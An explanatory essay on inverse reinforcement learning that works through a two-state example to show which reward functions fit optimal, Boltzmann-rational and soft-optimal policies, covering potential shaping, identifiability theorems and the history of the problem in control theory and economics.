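# What a policy reveals about the reward function that produced it

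## Rewards, policies and the problem of working backwards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, each action in a state, or each step from one state to the next. Training then shapes a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state or the probability of each action. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function from the policy, or from enough behaviour to estimate the policy.

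Researchers usually state both problems in the same model, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, since a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. The agent's score is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

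R may depend on the state s, on s and the action a, or on the whole transition, including the next state s′. In a single fixed environment, the last form is no more expressive than the second, because replacing R with its average over the possible next states leaves every policy's score unchanged. Skalse and Abate keep the last form because that average changes with the transition probabilities.

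Two quantities connect rewards to choices. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted reward from s onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. They define each other:

Q(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the actions a

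These are forms of the Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Exactly one pair of functions satisfies both lines, even though the definition looks circular. A computer can find that pair by starting from any guess and applying the equations repeatedly.

### A world with two states

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" always keeps the agent where it is, and "move" always takes it to the other state. Staying in B earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

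An agent that stays in B for ever collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2, so V(B) = 2. From A the best plan is to move, which earns nothing at once but puts the agent in B one step later, so V(A) = 0.5 × 2 = 1. The action values follow:

- Q(A, stay) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Q(A, move) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1
- Q(B, stay) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2
- Q(B, move) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

### Three ways from reward to policy

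An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q in their state, and no other policy has a higher expected discounted reward. If two actions tie, any mixture of them is also optimal, so some rewards have many optimal policies. Here the optimal policy is to move in A and stay in B. This policy shows which action is best in each state, but not by how much. The best action's Q is 1.5 higher than the other's in B and only 0.5 higher in A, yet the agent takes the best action with certainty in both.

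People and animals are rarely so consistent, and many IRL methods therefore assume a noisier agent. A Boltzmann-rational policy picks each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The number β sets how sharply the agent distinguishes good actions from bad. With β = 1 the agent in A moves 62% of the time; with β = 10 it does so more than 99% of the time. Every action keeps some probability, and costlier mistakes are rarer.

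A soft-optimal policy, also called the maximum causal entropy policy, looks similar but comes from a different objective. The agent maximises discounted reward plus a bonus, α times the entropy of its choice in each state it visits. Entropy measures randomness: it is zero for a certain choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. The solution again has an exponential form,

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)/α),

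but Q_soft obeys its own Bellman equation, in which a smooth stand-in for the maximum, α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′, b)/α), replaces V(s′). The Q in the Boltzmann formula assumes perfect play after the current step, although the agent will in fact go on making mistakes. Q_soft takes the later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. The second is better for someone who never misses a connection, while a traveller who allows for slips may well choose the first.

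In the two-state world the difference is small but visible. With β = 1 and α = 1 the three policies are:

| State and action | Q | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.5 | 0% | 38% | 41% |
| A, move | 1 | 100% | 62% | 59% |
| B, stay | 2 | 100% | 82% | 79% |
| B, move | 0.5 | 0% | 18% | 21% |

One reward function has produced three policies, so anyone inferring a reward function from a policy must first assume how the agent turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model. Most IRL algorithms use one of the three models above, but none of these exactly describes human decision-making. Inference is even harder when the observer does not know the agent's decision rule.

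### The inverse question

The question is then: given a policy, and given everything about the environment except the reward, which reward functions could have produced that policy?

Suppose the observer sees an agent that always moves in A and always stays in B, and assumes that it is optimal. The original reward, 1 for staying in B, fits this behavior. So does a reward that also pays 1 for moving out of A. Under that second reward, both states have value 2, the right action in each state is worth 2 and the wrong one is worth 1, so the optimal policy is the same as before. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, but only because it makes every policy optimal. Some systematic methods alter a reward without changing which policies are optimal, and the best known is potential shaping.

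Longer observation does not remove this ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) separate the statistical task from the inverse one. If the agent keeps returning to every state, the observer can estimate its policy by counting. For example, the share of visits to A in which the agent moved converges on the true probability. Counting also gives the transition probabilities for any action that the agent keeps trying. The observer must then infer the reward from these probabilities, which is the inverse problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit equally well even with infinite data. A reward is usually called "identifiable up to" some kind of change when the data determine everything about it except changes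 of that kind.

### Where the question comes from

Histories of the subject tend to begin with the control theorist Rudolf Kalman. In 1964 he studied systems whose state responds linearly to a control signal, with a cost quadratic in the state and the signal. He asked when a given control law is optimal for some such cost, and for which costs. A year earlier, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) had asked a similar question in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*. They started from an optimal policy and a system's constraints, looked for the criterion that leads to the policy, and found methods of solution for some simple cases.

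In the 1970s, economists took up the problem as one of inferring people's utility from their choices. This work grew into the field of dynamic discrete choice, which models decisions such as when to retire or whether to stay in education. The models assume that people always maximise their utility, but that each option's payoff includes a shock that the person sees and the economist does not, so the choices look random to the economist. The economist John Rust developed many of the field's methods. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) credit Rust's *Structural estimation of markov decision processes* (1994) with the finding that such models are generically not identified, meaning that the choices do not determine the preferences without further assumptions.

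Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that it is ill-posed, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. They intended this work for modelling how people and animals learn and for building agents that acquire a skill from demonstrations.

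The economists' model and the soft-optimal policy are mathematically equivalent, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. The proof adds an independent shock to the value of each action, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random quantities. The probability that a particular action then has the highest value is exactly the exponential formula for the soft-optimal policy with α = 1, and the expected highest value is, up to a constant, the same smooth maximum. The economists' model describes a decisive person with hidden reasons, while the soft-optimal policy describes an agent that gains from being unpredictable. Because a given reward produces the same policy in both, a record of states and actions can't show which description is right. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add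 that from an economist's standpoint it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own choices. That is a reasonable objection to the second description, but it doesn't affect how well the model fits the data.

### Who wants the answer

Economists infer preferences from behaviour mainly to predict what people will do in conditions that nobody has yet observed. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour can fail under a new government policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so there is almost no record of how buyers respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated the preferences behind Danish car ownership and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates.

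The two-state world shows why the choice among fitting rewards matters. A reward only for staying in B and a reward for both staying in B and moving predict the same behaviour while the path out of A works. Suppose the path breaks, so that "move" leaves the agent in A, and an agent there replans for the new conditions. Under the first reward it has nothing to gain from either action, while under the second it will keep choosing "move" for ever.

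Skalse and Abate note that when the aim is to imitate a demonstrator, any reward that helps the imitation is good enough. An auditor who wants to check what a finished system's training rewarded needs the actual reward, and a reward that reproduces the system's behaviour perfectly could still be the wrong one.

Others want recovery to fail, and call a successful recovery a privacy "leak". Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, describe forest rangers whose patrol routes reflect where the animals are. A poacher who watches the patrols can infer the reward and so find the animals. Rewards can also contain personal information. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) describes a service in which each user judges the outcome by a personal reward function, and Prakash,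 Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, point to shopping recommenders that track how long a customer hovers over an item without buying it. Prakash and colleagues call using IRL against such a system a reward reconstruction attack, in which an attacker who knows the environment and the policy works back to the reward.

Researchers agree less on how closely a recovered reward must match the original to count as a leak. Prakash and colleagues rescale the original and reconstructed rewards and measure the numerical distance between them. Chirra and colleagues object that rewards can differ numerically and still reveal the same preferences, and they grade a recovery by what it preserves. The most revealing recovery preserves the policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by expected reward. A less revealing one preserves only the set of optimal policies. Doubling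 the reward for staying in B changes the numbers but not the ordering. Adding a payment for leaving A keeps the optimal policy but changes the ordering. For an agent that starts in A, always moving and always staying both earned nothing before the payment, but always moving now earns 4/3. Chirra and colleagues' grading seems the better guide to what an observer has learned, because an observer who wants to know someone's preferences has little use for the scale of the numbers.

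### Three questions to keep apart

Talk of "the reward behind the behaviour" can mean at least three things.

Once the observer has fixed an environment and a behavioural model, the reward functions that fit the policy form a mathematically determined set. For the agent that moves in A and stays in B, this set includes functions that reward staying in B, with or without a reward for leaving A.

The reward function the trainers used is a matter of historical fact, usually recorded in a few lines of code. If training worked as the behavioural model assumes, that function is in the set of reward functions compatible with the policy, but identifying it takes other knowledge, such as the kinds of reward function that designers tend to write. If training stopped early or went wrong, the true reward function may not be in the set. The question does not arise in a study of retirement decisions, because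 no one used a reward function to train the people being studied.

The policy alone doesn't show what the agent itself pursues. Suppose state B, which gives the reward, is also the only state with a lamp. An agent that goes to B and stays there may be pursuing the reward or the light. It may also be pursuing nothing, since a two-line table with the entries "in A, move" and "in B, stay" has exactly the same policy. To find out whether the light matters, someone would have to move the lamp to A and watch what the agent does.

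## What proofs say about perfectly optimal policies

The simplest behavioural model assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell derived in a few lines which rewards fit such an agent when the reward depends only on the current state.

### Which rewards fit

Write the reward as a list R with one number per state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities for an agent that follows its policy π, so that the entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of going from s to s′. Let P_a be the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. Under π, each state is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives

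V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix.

The policy is optimal if no other action, in any state, is worth more than the one the agent takes. Action a in state s is worth R(s) plus γ times the average value of the next state. Since R(s) is the same for every action, it drops out of the comparison, and so does the factor γ. Only the destinations matter: P_πV must be at least as large as P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

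(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The inequality must hold for each state. With 100 states and 4 actions, a policy that picks one action per state gives 300 inequalities, one for each unchosen action in each state.

In the two-state world, with γ = 0.5, the agent moves in A and stays in B. Staying in B for ever makes V(B) = 2R(B), and so V(A) = R(A) + 0.5 × 2R(B) = R(A) + R(B). The alternative in A is to stay there, and the condition rules out a gain from this if V(B) ≥ V(A). The alternative in B is to move to A, which gives V(B) ≥ V(A) again. Both reduce to

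R(B) ≥ R(A).

An observer who sees the complete, noise-free policy learns only that state B has a higher reward than state A. The reward might be 1 in B and 0 in A, or a million in B and 0 in A, or negative in both but closer to zero in B.

The condition is linear in R, so the fitting rewards form a cone, which means that any positive multiple of a fitting reward also fits, as does the sum of any two. In the two-state world, the cone is half of the plane of all pairs (R(A), R(B)). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a geometric picture that also covers rewards for actions. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's expected reward is then the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. The lists for all possible policies fill a many-sided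 solid, and the observed policy is a point on its surface. The fitting rewards are the directions in which no other point of the solid lies further out, called the normal cone. A policy that picks one action per state sits at a corner. A policy that mixes tied actions can lie on an edge or a face, where fewer directions qualify.

It is also possible to list the fitting rewards directly instead of testing candidates. Metelli and colleagues found such a description in 2021, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts it to tasks with a fixed number of steps. For a task without end, choose any number V(s) for each state and any penalty, zero or more, for each action that the policy never takes. Then

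R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state) − penalty(s, a)

fits the policy, and every fitting reward has this form. The original reward, 1 for staying in B, comes from V(A) = 1, V(B) = 2, a penalty of 0.5 for staying in A and a penalty of 1.5 for moving out of B. A reward for states and actions has four numbers here, and the recipe has four free choices. The two values can be anything and the two penalties need only not be negative, so the policy pins down none of the four numbers.

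### Every policy is optimal for some reward

A constant reward satisfies Ng and Russell's condition for every policy, because where the agent goes makes no difference when all states are worth the same.

Excluding constant rewards does not help much if rewards may depend on actions. For any policy that picks one action in each state, we can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy does and 0 otherwise. The policy then collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can collect more. For the agent that moves in A and stays in B, this reward function gives 1 for moving out of A and 1 for staying in B. In the recipe above, this corresponds to setting both values to 2 and both penalties to 1.

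It follows that "this agent behaves optimally for some reward function" is true of anything that has a policy, including an agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever. The claim is informative only if the observer restricts the candidate reward functions. Suppose the reward can depend only on the state. For the agent that moves back and forth, leaving A is optimal only if V(B) ≥ V(A), and leaving B is optimal only if V(A) ≥ V(B), so the two states must have the same reward. An agent that always stays where it is is also optimal only if the rewards are equal. Of the four policies that pick one action per state, only "go to A and stay" and "go to B and stay" are optimal for a state reward that is not constant.

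This gives the observer information about the reward, but only under the assumption that the reward depends on the state alone. If someone had trained the shuttling agent with a reward for moving, an observer who made that assumption would wrongly conclude that the agent's reward was constant.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, came to the ambiguity from the designer's side. Designers often add small extra rewards as hints, so that an agent learns faster. A careless hint can change the task. If each step towards a goal earns a bonus and steps away cost nothing, an agent may do better by going back and forth than by arriving. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential, a number Φ(s) for each state, and adds to the reward for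 each step

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the intuition is that the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero, so that an agent gains nothing by going in circles (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

The proof with discounting follows the agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on. Shaping adds to the total

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and later terms cancel in the same way. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. The return of every path from s₀ therefore changes by exactly −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. All policies shift by the same amount, so their ordering and the set of optimal policies stay the same. In tasks that can end, Φ has to be zero in the final states, since otherwise a leftover term would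 favour some endings over others.

With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, the two-state world looks like this:

| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, move | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B, move | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Shaping lowers both Q values in B by the same amount, so the right action still beats the wrong one by 0.5 in A and by 1.5 in B. In terms of the recipe, shaping changes the values but not the penalties. Someone reading the shaped reward might still take it for a different task, because it gives the agent as much reward for travelling to B as for each step spent there, and a negative reward for leaving.

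Shaping can also make a reward of zero everywhere look like a structured task. The same Φ turns it into rewards of 0, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, although all policies still earn the same from any given start. In tasks that never end, adding a constant to every reward is also a form of shaping. For example, at γ = 0.5, setting Φ to −2 in every state adds 1 to each reward.

Watching the agent learn does not necessarily help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose starting estimates of Q include the potential. Wiewiora proved that the two make the same updates throughout learning and, for a broad class of decision rules, behave indistinguishably. For such learners, an observer who saw every action in training would still need to know the starting estimates to tell whether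 shaping rewards were used.

Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form changes the optimal policy in some environment. Potential shaping is therefore the only safe bonus for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. In a particular environment, many other changes are safe too. For example, raising the penalty for staying in A from 0.5 to 1,000 is not potential shaping, but the agent still moves in A and stays in B.

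### How much an optimal policy leaves open

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns what the observer sees, such as an optimal policy. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The ambiguity of the data source is the way these classes partition the set of all rewards. With unlimited data, an observer can learn which class contains the true reward, but cannot distinguish between rewards within that class.

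The same idea applies to uses of a recovered reward. The ambiguity is harmless for computing g(R) when any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. Anything computed from the observed data is at least as ambiguous as the data, because no calculation can restore a distinction that is missing from the data.

Skalse and colleagues prove that even an observer who saw the whole Q-function, which contains more information than any policy computed from it, could not detect one kind of change to the reward. They call it S′-redistribution, and it covers any change to R(s, a, s′) that keeps its average over the next states the same. Suppose "move" in A reaches B 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in A. A reward of 1 for reaching B and 0 for staying in A averages 0.8 per attempt, and so does a reward of 0 for reaching B and 4 for staying in A. The two rewards therefore have the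 same Q-function and the same optimal policies. In a deterministic environment, S′-redistribution can change only the rewards for transitions that never happen. If the observer assumes that rewards do not depend on the next state, this ambiguity disappears.

An optimal policy leaves far more open. Skalse and colleagues define an optimality-preserving transformation as a change from R₁ to R₂ for which some function Ψ of the states satisfies

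average over next states s′ of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under R₁. Here Ψ acts as a new value function. Since equality holds for at least one action in each state, Ψ(s) is the largest value that the left side takes in s. That is the Bellman equation for R₂, which has only one solution, so Ψ must be the value function of R₂. The actions that reach equality are then the optimal actions under R₂, and by definition they are also the optimal actions under R₁. In the other direction, if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions everywhere, the value function of R₂ will serve as Ψ.

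An optimal policy that gives some probability to every optimal action, for example by mixing evenly over them, provably determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. These transformations include potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

The theorem needs the condition about mixing. If the agent may pick just one of several tied actions, the observer cannot tell an inferior action from an equally good one, and the zero reward fits every policy again. If the agent is known to mix, the inequality in the two-state world tightens to R(B) > R(A). Skalse and colleagues also assume that the policy depends only on which actions are optimal. This rules out schemes they call pathological, in which an agent could encode its entire reward function in the decimal places of its probability of choosing one of two tied actions. Such schemes seem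 unlikely to arise by accident.

An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour, and not its policy in every state, learns even less. Suppose the agent starts in B, where staying gives a reward of 1 per step, and that staying in A would give 1.9 per step. Staying in B for ever has a value of 2. Leaving gives no reward on the first step and then 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.9, so the agent never leaves B, although the reward in A is nearly twice as large. The observer never sees what the agent would do in A, and can conclude only that rewards there are too low to make leaving B worthwhile.

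### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to perform the same task in the same environment. Any reward in the class has the same optimal policies as the true one, so a policy that is optimal for the recovered reward is also optimal for the true reward. Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion for the noisier behavioural models.

The argument assumes that the planner finds an optimum. If the recovered reward function also gives reward for leaving A, a learner that starts in A and settles on always moving can score fairly well on it while getting no true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy ordering, since practical learning algorithms often miss the optimum.

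A change in the environment causes a worse problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that if some actions have different transition probabilities in the new environment, then for any true reward there is another that differs from it only by S′-redistribution in the old environment but gives those actions any chosen average rewards in the new one. In the earlier example, the move succeeds 80% of the time, and the true reward is 1 for arriving in B and 0 for failing. A reward of 8 for arriving and −28 for failing has the same average, since 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 28 = 0.8. If the success rate drops to 50%, the true reward averages 0.5 per attempt and the other averages −10. The same method works for any target other than −10, because the rewards for arriving and failing only have to satisfy two linear equations, which always have a solution when the two success rates differ.

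This result depends on rewards that can vary with the next state. Ruling them out removes S′-redistribution, but it doesn't guarantee safe transfer. The shaped reward in the table gives 0.5 for moving in A. It can be computed from the actual step or stored as a fixed number for each state and action, and the two versions assign the same reward to every step the agent can take until the path out of A breaks. After that, a failed move earns γΦ(A) − Φ(A) = 0 under the first version, and the agent has no reason to keep trying. Under the second, each failed attempt still earns 0.5, and the agent will keep trying forever.

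### Choosing one reward anyway

Many applications need a single reward function, not a cone of them. Ng and Russell called the abundance of fitting rewards "degeneracy" and proposed heuristics for picking one that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from other policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cevher, 2020) states this as an optimisation problem. For each state, the method takes the average value of the next state after the agent's action and subtracts the corresponding value for the best alternative action. It adds up these margins over all states and subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. It then picks the fitting reward with the highest total, subject to a limit on the size of each reward. The λ term favours rewards that are zero in most states.

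In the two-state world, with rewards between −1 and 1, the margin in each state is R(B) − R(A). The method therefore maximises

2[R(B) − R(A)] − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

For any λ below 2, the inferred reward is R(B) = 1 and R(A) = −1, so A looks like a state the agent has reason to avoid. For λ above 2, the inferred reward is zero in both states. If the observer allows only rewards between 0 and 1, a λ below 2 gives R(B) = 1 and R(A) = 0, and A looks neutral. The agent's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the differences come from λ and the permitted range, which the observer chose.

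Such rules are conventions, but some are better than others. If the people who train agents usually reward only a few states, penalizing non-zero rewards will tend to lead towards the reward function they used. But evidence that they usually do this has to come from knowledge of the trainers, because the policy fits all the candidate reward functions equally well.

Imitation can succeed without identifying the true reward function. Cevher also describes a method for rewards that are weighted sums of known features of the states, with a limit on the size of the weights. Each round finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes an optimal policy for those weights. The rounds continue until the margin is very small. Some mixture of the policies found then has nearly the same average features as the demonstrator, so it scores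 nearly as well as the demonstrator under every permitted set of weights, including the true one.

A more recent approach estimates the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour and postpones choosing one. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) follows Metelli and colleagues in taking this approach. Earlier work of this kind had mostly assumed an observer who could experiment in the environment and question the demonstrator at will, but *Offline Inverse RL* works from a fixed record of past behaviour. For state rewards in the two-state world, such a method would return the inequality R(B) ≥ R(A) without choosing specific values for R(A) and R(B).

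## What proofs say about randomised policies and about several environments

An optimal policy doesn't show how bad the avoided actions are, so their penalties can be any number from zero upwards. An agent that sometimes takes the worse action reveals more about the reward function, provided that it takes that action less often when doing so would lose more reward.

### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

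If the reward for staying in A changes from 0 to −10 in the two-state world and nothing else does, the optimal policy is still to move in A and stay in B, so an optimal agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the change. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1, the value of staying in A drops from 0.5 to −9.5 while the value of moving remains 1, so the probability of staying falls from about 0.38 to about 0.00003.

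Randomness alone does not make a policy more informative about the reward. An epsilon-greedy agent, common in reinforcement learning, picks an action at random with a small fixed probability ε and otherwise takes the best one. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it stays in A 5% of the time whether the reward for staying is 0 or −10. Anyone who knows ε can compute the optimal policy from the epsilon-greedy one and vice versa, so both are consistent with the same set of reward functions.

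With a Boltzmann-rational agent, the observer can calculate the penalties. Dividing the probability of the best action by that of another action cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves exp(β × the difference in Q). Hence

penalty(s, a) = (1/β) log[π(best action | s) / π(a | s)].

Under the original reward, the probabilities of 62% and 38% in A give a penalty of 0.5, and those of 82% and 18% in B give 1.5. The recipe needs exactly these penalties to produce the original reward. Only V(A) and V(B) are still free.

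### Every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy

Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for soft-optimal policies. Call the smooth maximum of Q_soft in a state its soft value, v(s). The formula for the soft-optimal policy then becomes

π(a | s) = exp[(Q_soft(s, a) − v(s))/α],

and taking logarithms gives α log π(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − v(s). Q_soft is the immediate reward plus the discounted average soft value of the next state. Writing T(s′ | s, a) for the transition probabilities and solving for the reward gives

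R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

Every reward that fits the policy must therefore have this form for some v. The theorem adds that every v works. To see why, choose any number v(s) for each state and define R by the formula. The reward plus the discounted average of v is then α log π(a | s) + v(s). Its smooth maximum over the actions is

α log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(v(s)/α) = v(s),

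because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation for R. As Kang shows, applying that equation to two different guesses shrinks the largest gap between them by at least a factor of γ, so it has only one solution. It follows that v really is the soft value function of R, and that π is its soft-optimal policy.

The theorem agrees with a count of the unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy has k probabilities in each state, but they add up to 1, so it supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n of the reward's numbers undetermined, one v(s) for each state. With 100 states and 4 actions, a soft-optimal policy gives 300 equations for 400 unknowns, whereas an optimal policy gave 300 inequalities.

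Here are two of the rewards that fit the soft-optimal agent in the two-state world, with α = 1:

| State and action | Probability | Reward if v(A) = v(B) = 0 | Reward if v(A) = 1.76 and v(B) = 2.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 41% | −0.88 | 0 |
| A, move | 59% | −0.53 | 0 |
| B, stay | 79% | −0.23 | 1 |
| B, move | 21% | −1.58 | 0 |

The last column is the original reward. The column before it is the logarithm of the probabilities, which is the reward one would infer for an agent that ignores the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly treat the value function as constant and so assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. The logarithmic reward reproduces the policy perfectly but can fail when the environment changes. If the path out of A breaks, an agent with the logarithmic reward would still choose "move" 59% of the time, while an agent with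 the original reward would have no preference.

The two rewards give the same difference in return between any two whole paths that start in the same state. Under the original reward, moving to B and staying there earns 1, and staying in A forever earns 0. Under the logarithmic reward, the same two paths earn −0.76 and −1.76, which is also a difference of 1.

This is expected, because the two rewards differ by potential shaping. The terms in v are shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for rewards that may also depend on the next state. They show that Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies both determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, with no other ambiguity. Kang credits two economists, Magnac and Thesmar, with proving much earlier, in 2002, that utilities which produce the same choice probabilities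 differ only by a potential.

Neither kind of change affects the policy ordering, so the observer can rank every policy, including those nobody has run. For example, the observer can't tell from a perfect agent's behaviour whether moving out of A also gives a reward of 1, but can tell from the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1. With that extra reward, the Boltzmann-rational agent takes the right action 73% of the time in both states, instead of 62% in A and 82% in B.

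Mistakes also take the agent to places that a perfect agent would never visit. The agent in the earlier example never leaves B, although staying in A would give a reward of 1.9 per step. Leaving is worth only 0.1 less than staying, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 leaves 48% of the time, and the observer soon sees what it does in A. Skalse and colleagues prove that recorded behaviour from a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent is as informative as the policy itself, except about transitions that the agent cannot reach from its starting states.

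### What the observer must know, and for how long to watch

The theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's decision rule, the value of β or α, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. If α is unknown, the policy still determines R/α up to shaping, as dividing the formula for R by α shows. The observer therefore loses only the scale of R and can still order policies correctly. Mistakes about the discount factor or the decision rule are more serious, because the observer then misjudges how much of an action's value to the agent comes from future rewards.

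The proofs also assume that the policy is known exactly, which is hard to achieve for rare actions. With the reward of −10, the Boltzmann-rational agent stays in A about once in 36,000 visits. An observer who records 10,000 visits has a 76% chance of never seeing it stay, and could then conclude only that the penalty is large. A million visits would contain about 27 stays, enough to estimate the penalty of 10.5 to within roughly 0.2.

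Too much noise is also a problem, because a nearly random agent takes good and bad actions at almost the same rate. With two actions and a fixed number of visits, the estimate of the penalty is most precise when the agent errs about 8% of the time, according to the usual large-sample formula for the error of a log-ratio. One agent will not err at that rate everywhere, because if β produces it for a penalty of 0.5, the agent will almost never make a mistake with a penalty of 10.

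Most of this theory concerns finite sets of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to very general spaces, including continuous ones such as the positions and speeds of a robot arm, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The result is nearly the same as in the finite case. A soft-optimal agent's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that matter only in situations of probability zero.

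They also work out how fast an observer can learn. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the observer has n recorded episodes. Their method chooses the weights that minimise the gap between the demonstrator's recorded score and the best attainable score, with the entropy bonus included. Once n is large enough, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the error. In deterministic environments, if the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a reward of this form, no method can do better except by logarithmic factors. In random environments, the guarantees don't show that the method is this close to optimal, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is unclear whether any method can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

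The 1/n rate applies to a measure of error that counts a change in the weights by how strongly it affects the agent's choices. The result assumes that no change in the weights amounts to pure shaping, which would not affect the choices at all. It still allows changes that have a very small effect, and the estimated weights can be far off in the direction of such a change while the measured error is tiny.

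### Deadlines

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) defines two degrees of identifiability. A reward is weakly identifiable if the behaviour determines the total reward of each path, up to a constant shared by all paths from the same start. It is strongly identifiable if the behaviour determines the reward for every state and action, up to a single constant.

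Weak identifiability provably holds for every soft-optimal agent in a deterministic environment with one starting state. Such an agent can choose any available path, and without discounting it follows each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward (for α = 1). The ratio of two paths' probabilities therefore determines the difference in their total rewards.

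Random environments can break this link. Kim and colleagues give the example of a world in which every action sends the agent to a state picked uniformly at random. Suppose one state's reward is 10 higher than the rest. The agent cannot influence how often it reaches that state, so its soft-optimal policy is to choose actions at random, as it would if all states had the same reward. The observer still gets the policy ordering right, trivially, because all policies have the same expected return, but cannot learn from the behaviour that one state is much better than the others.

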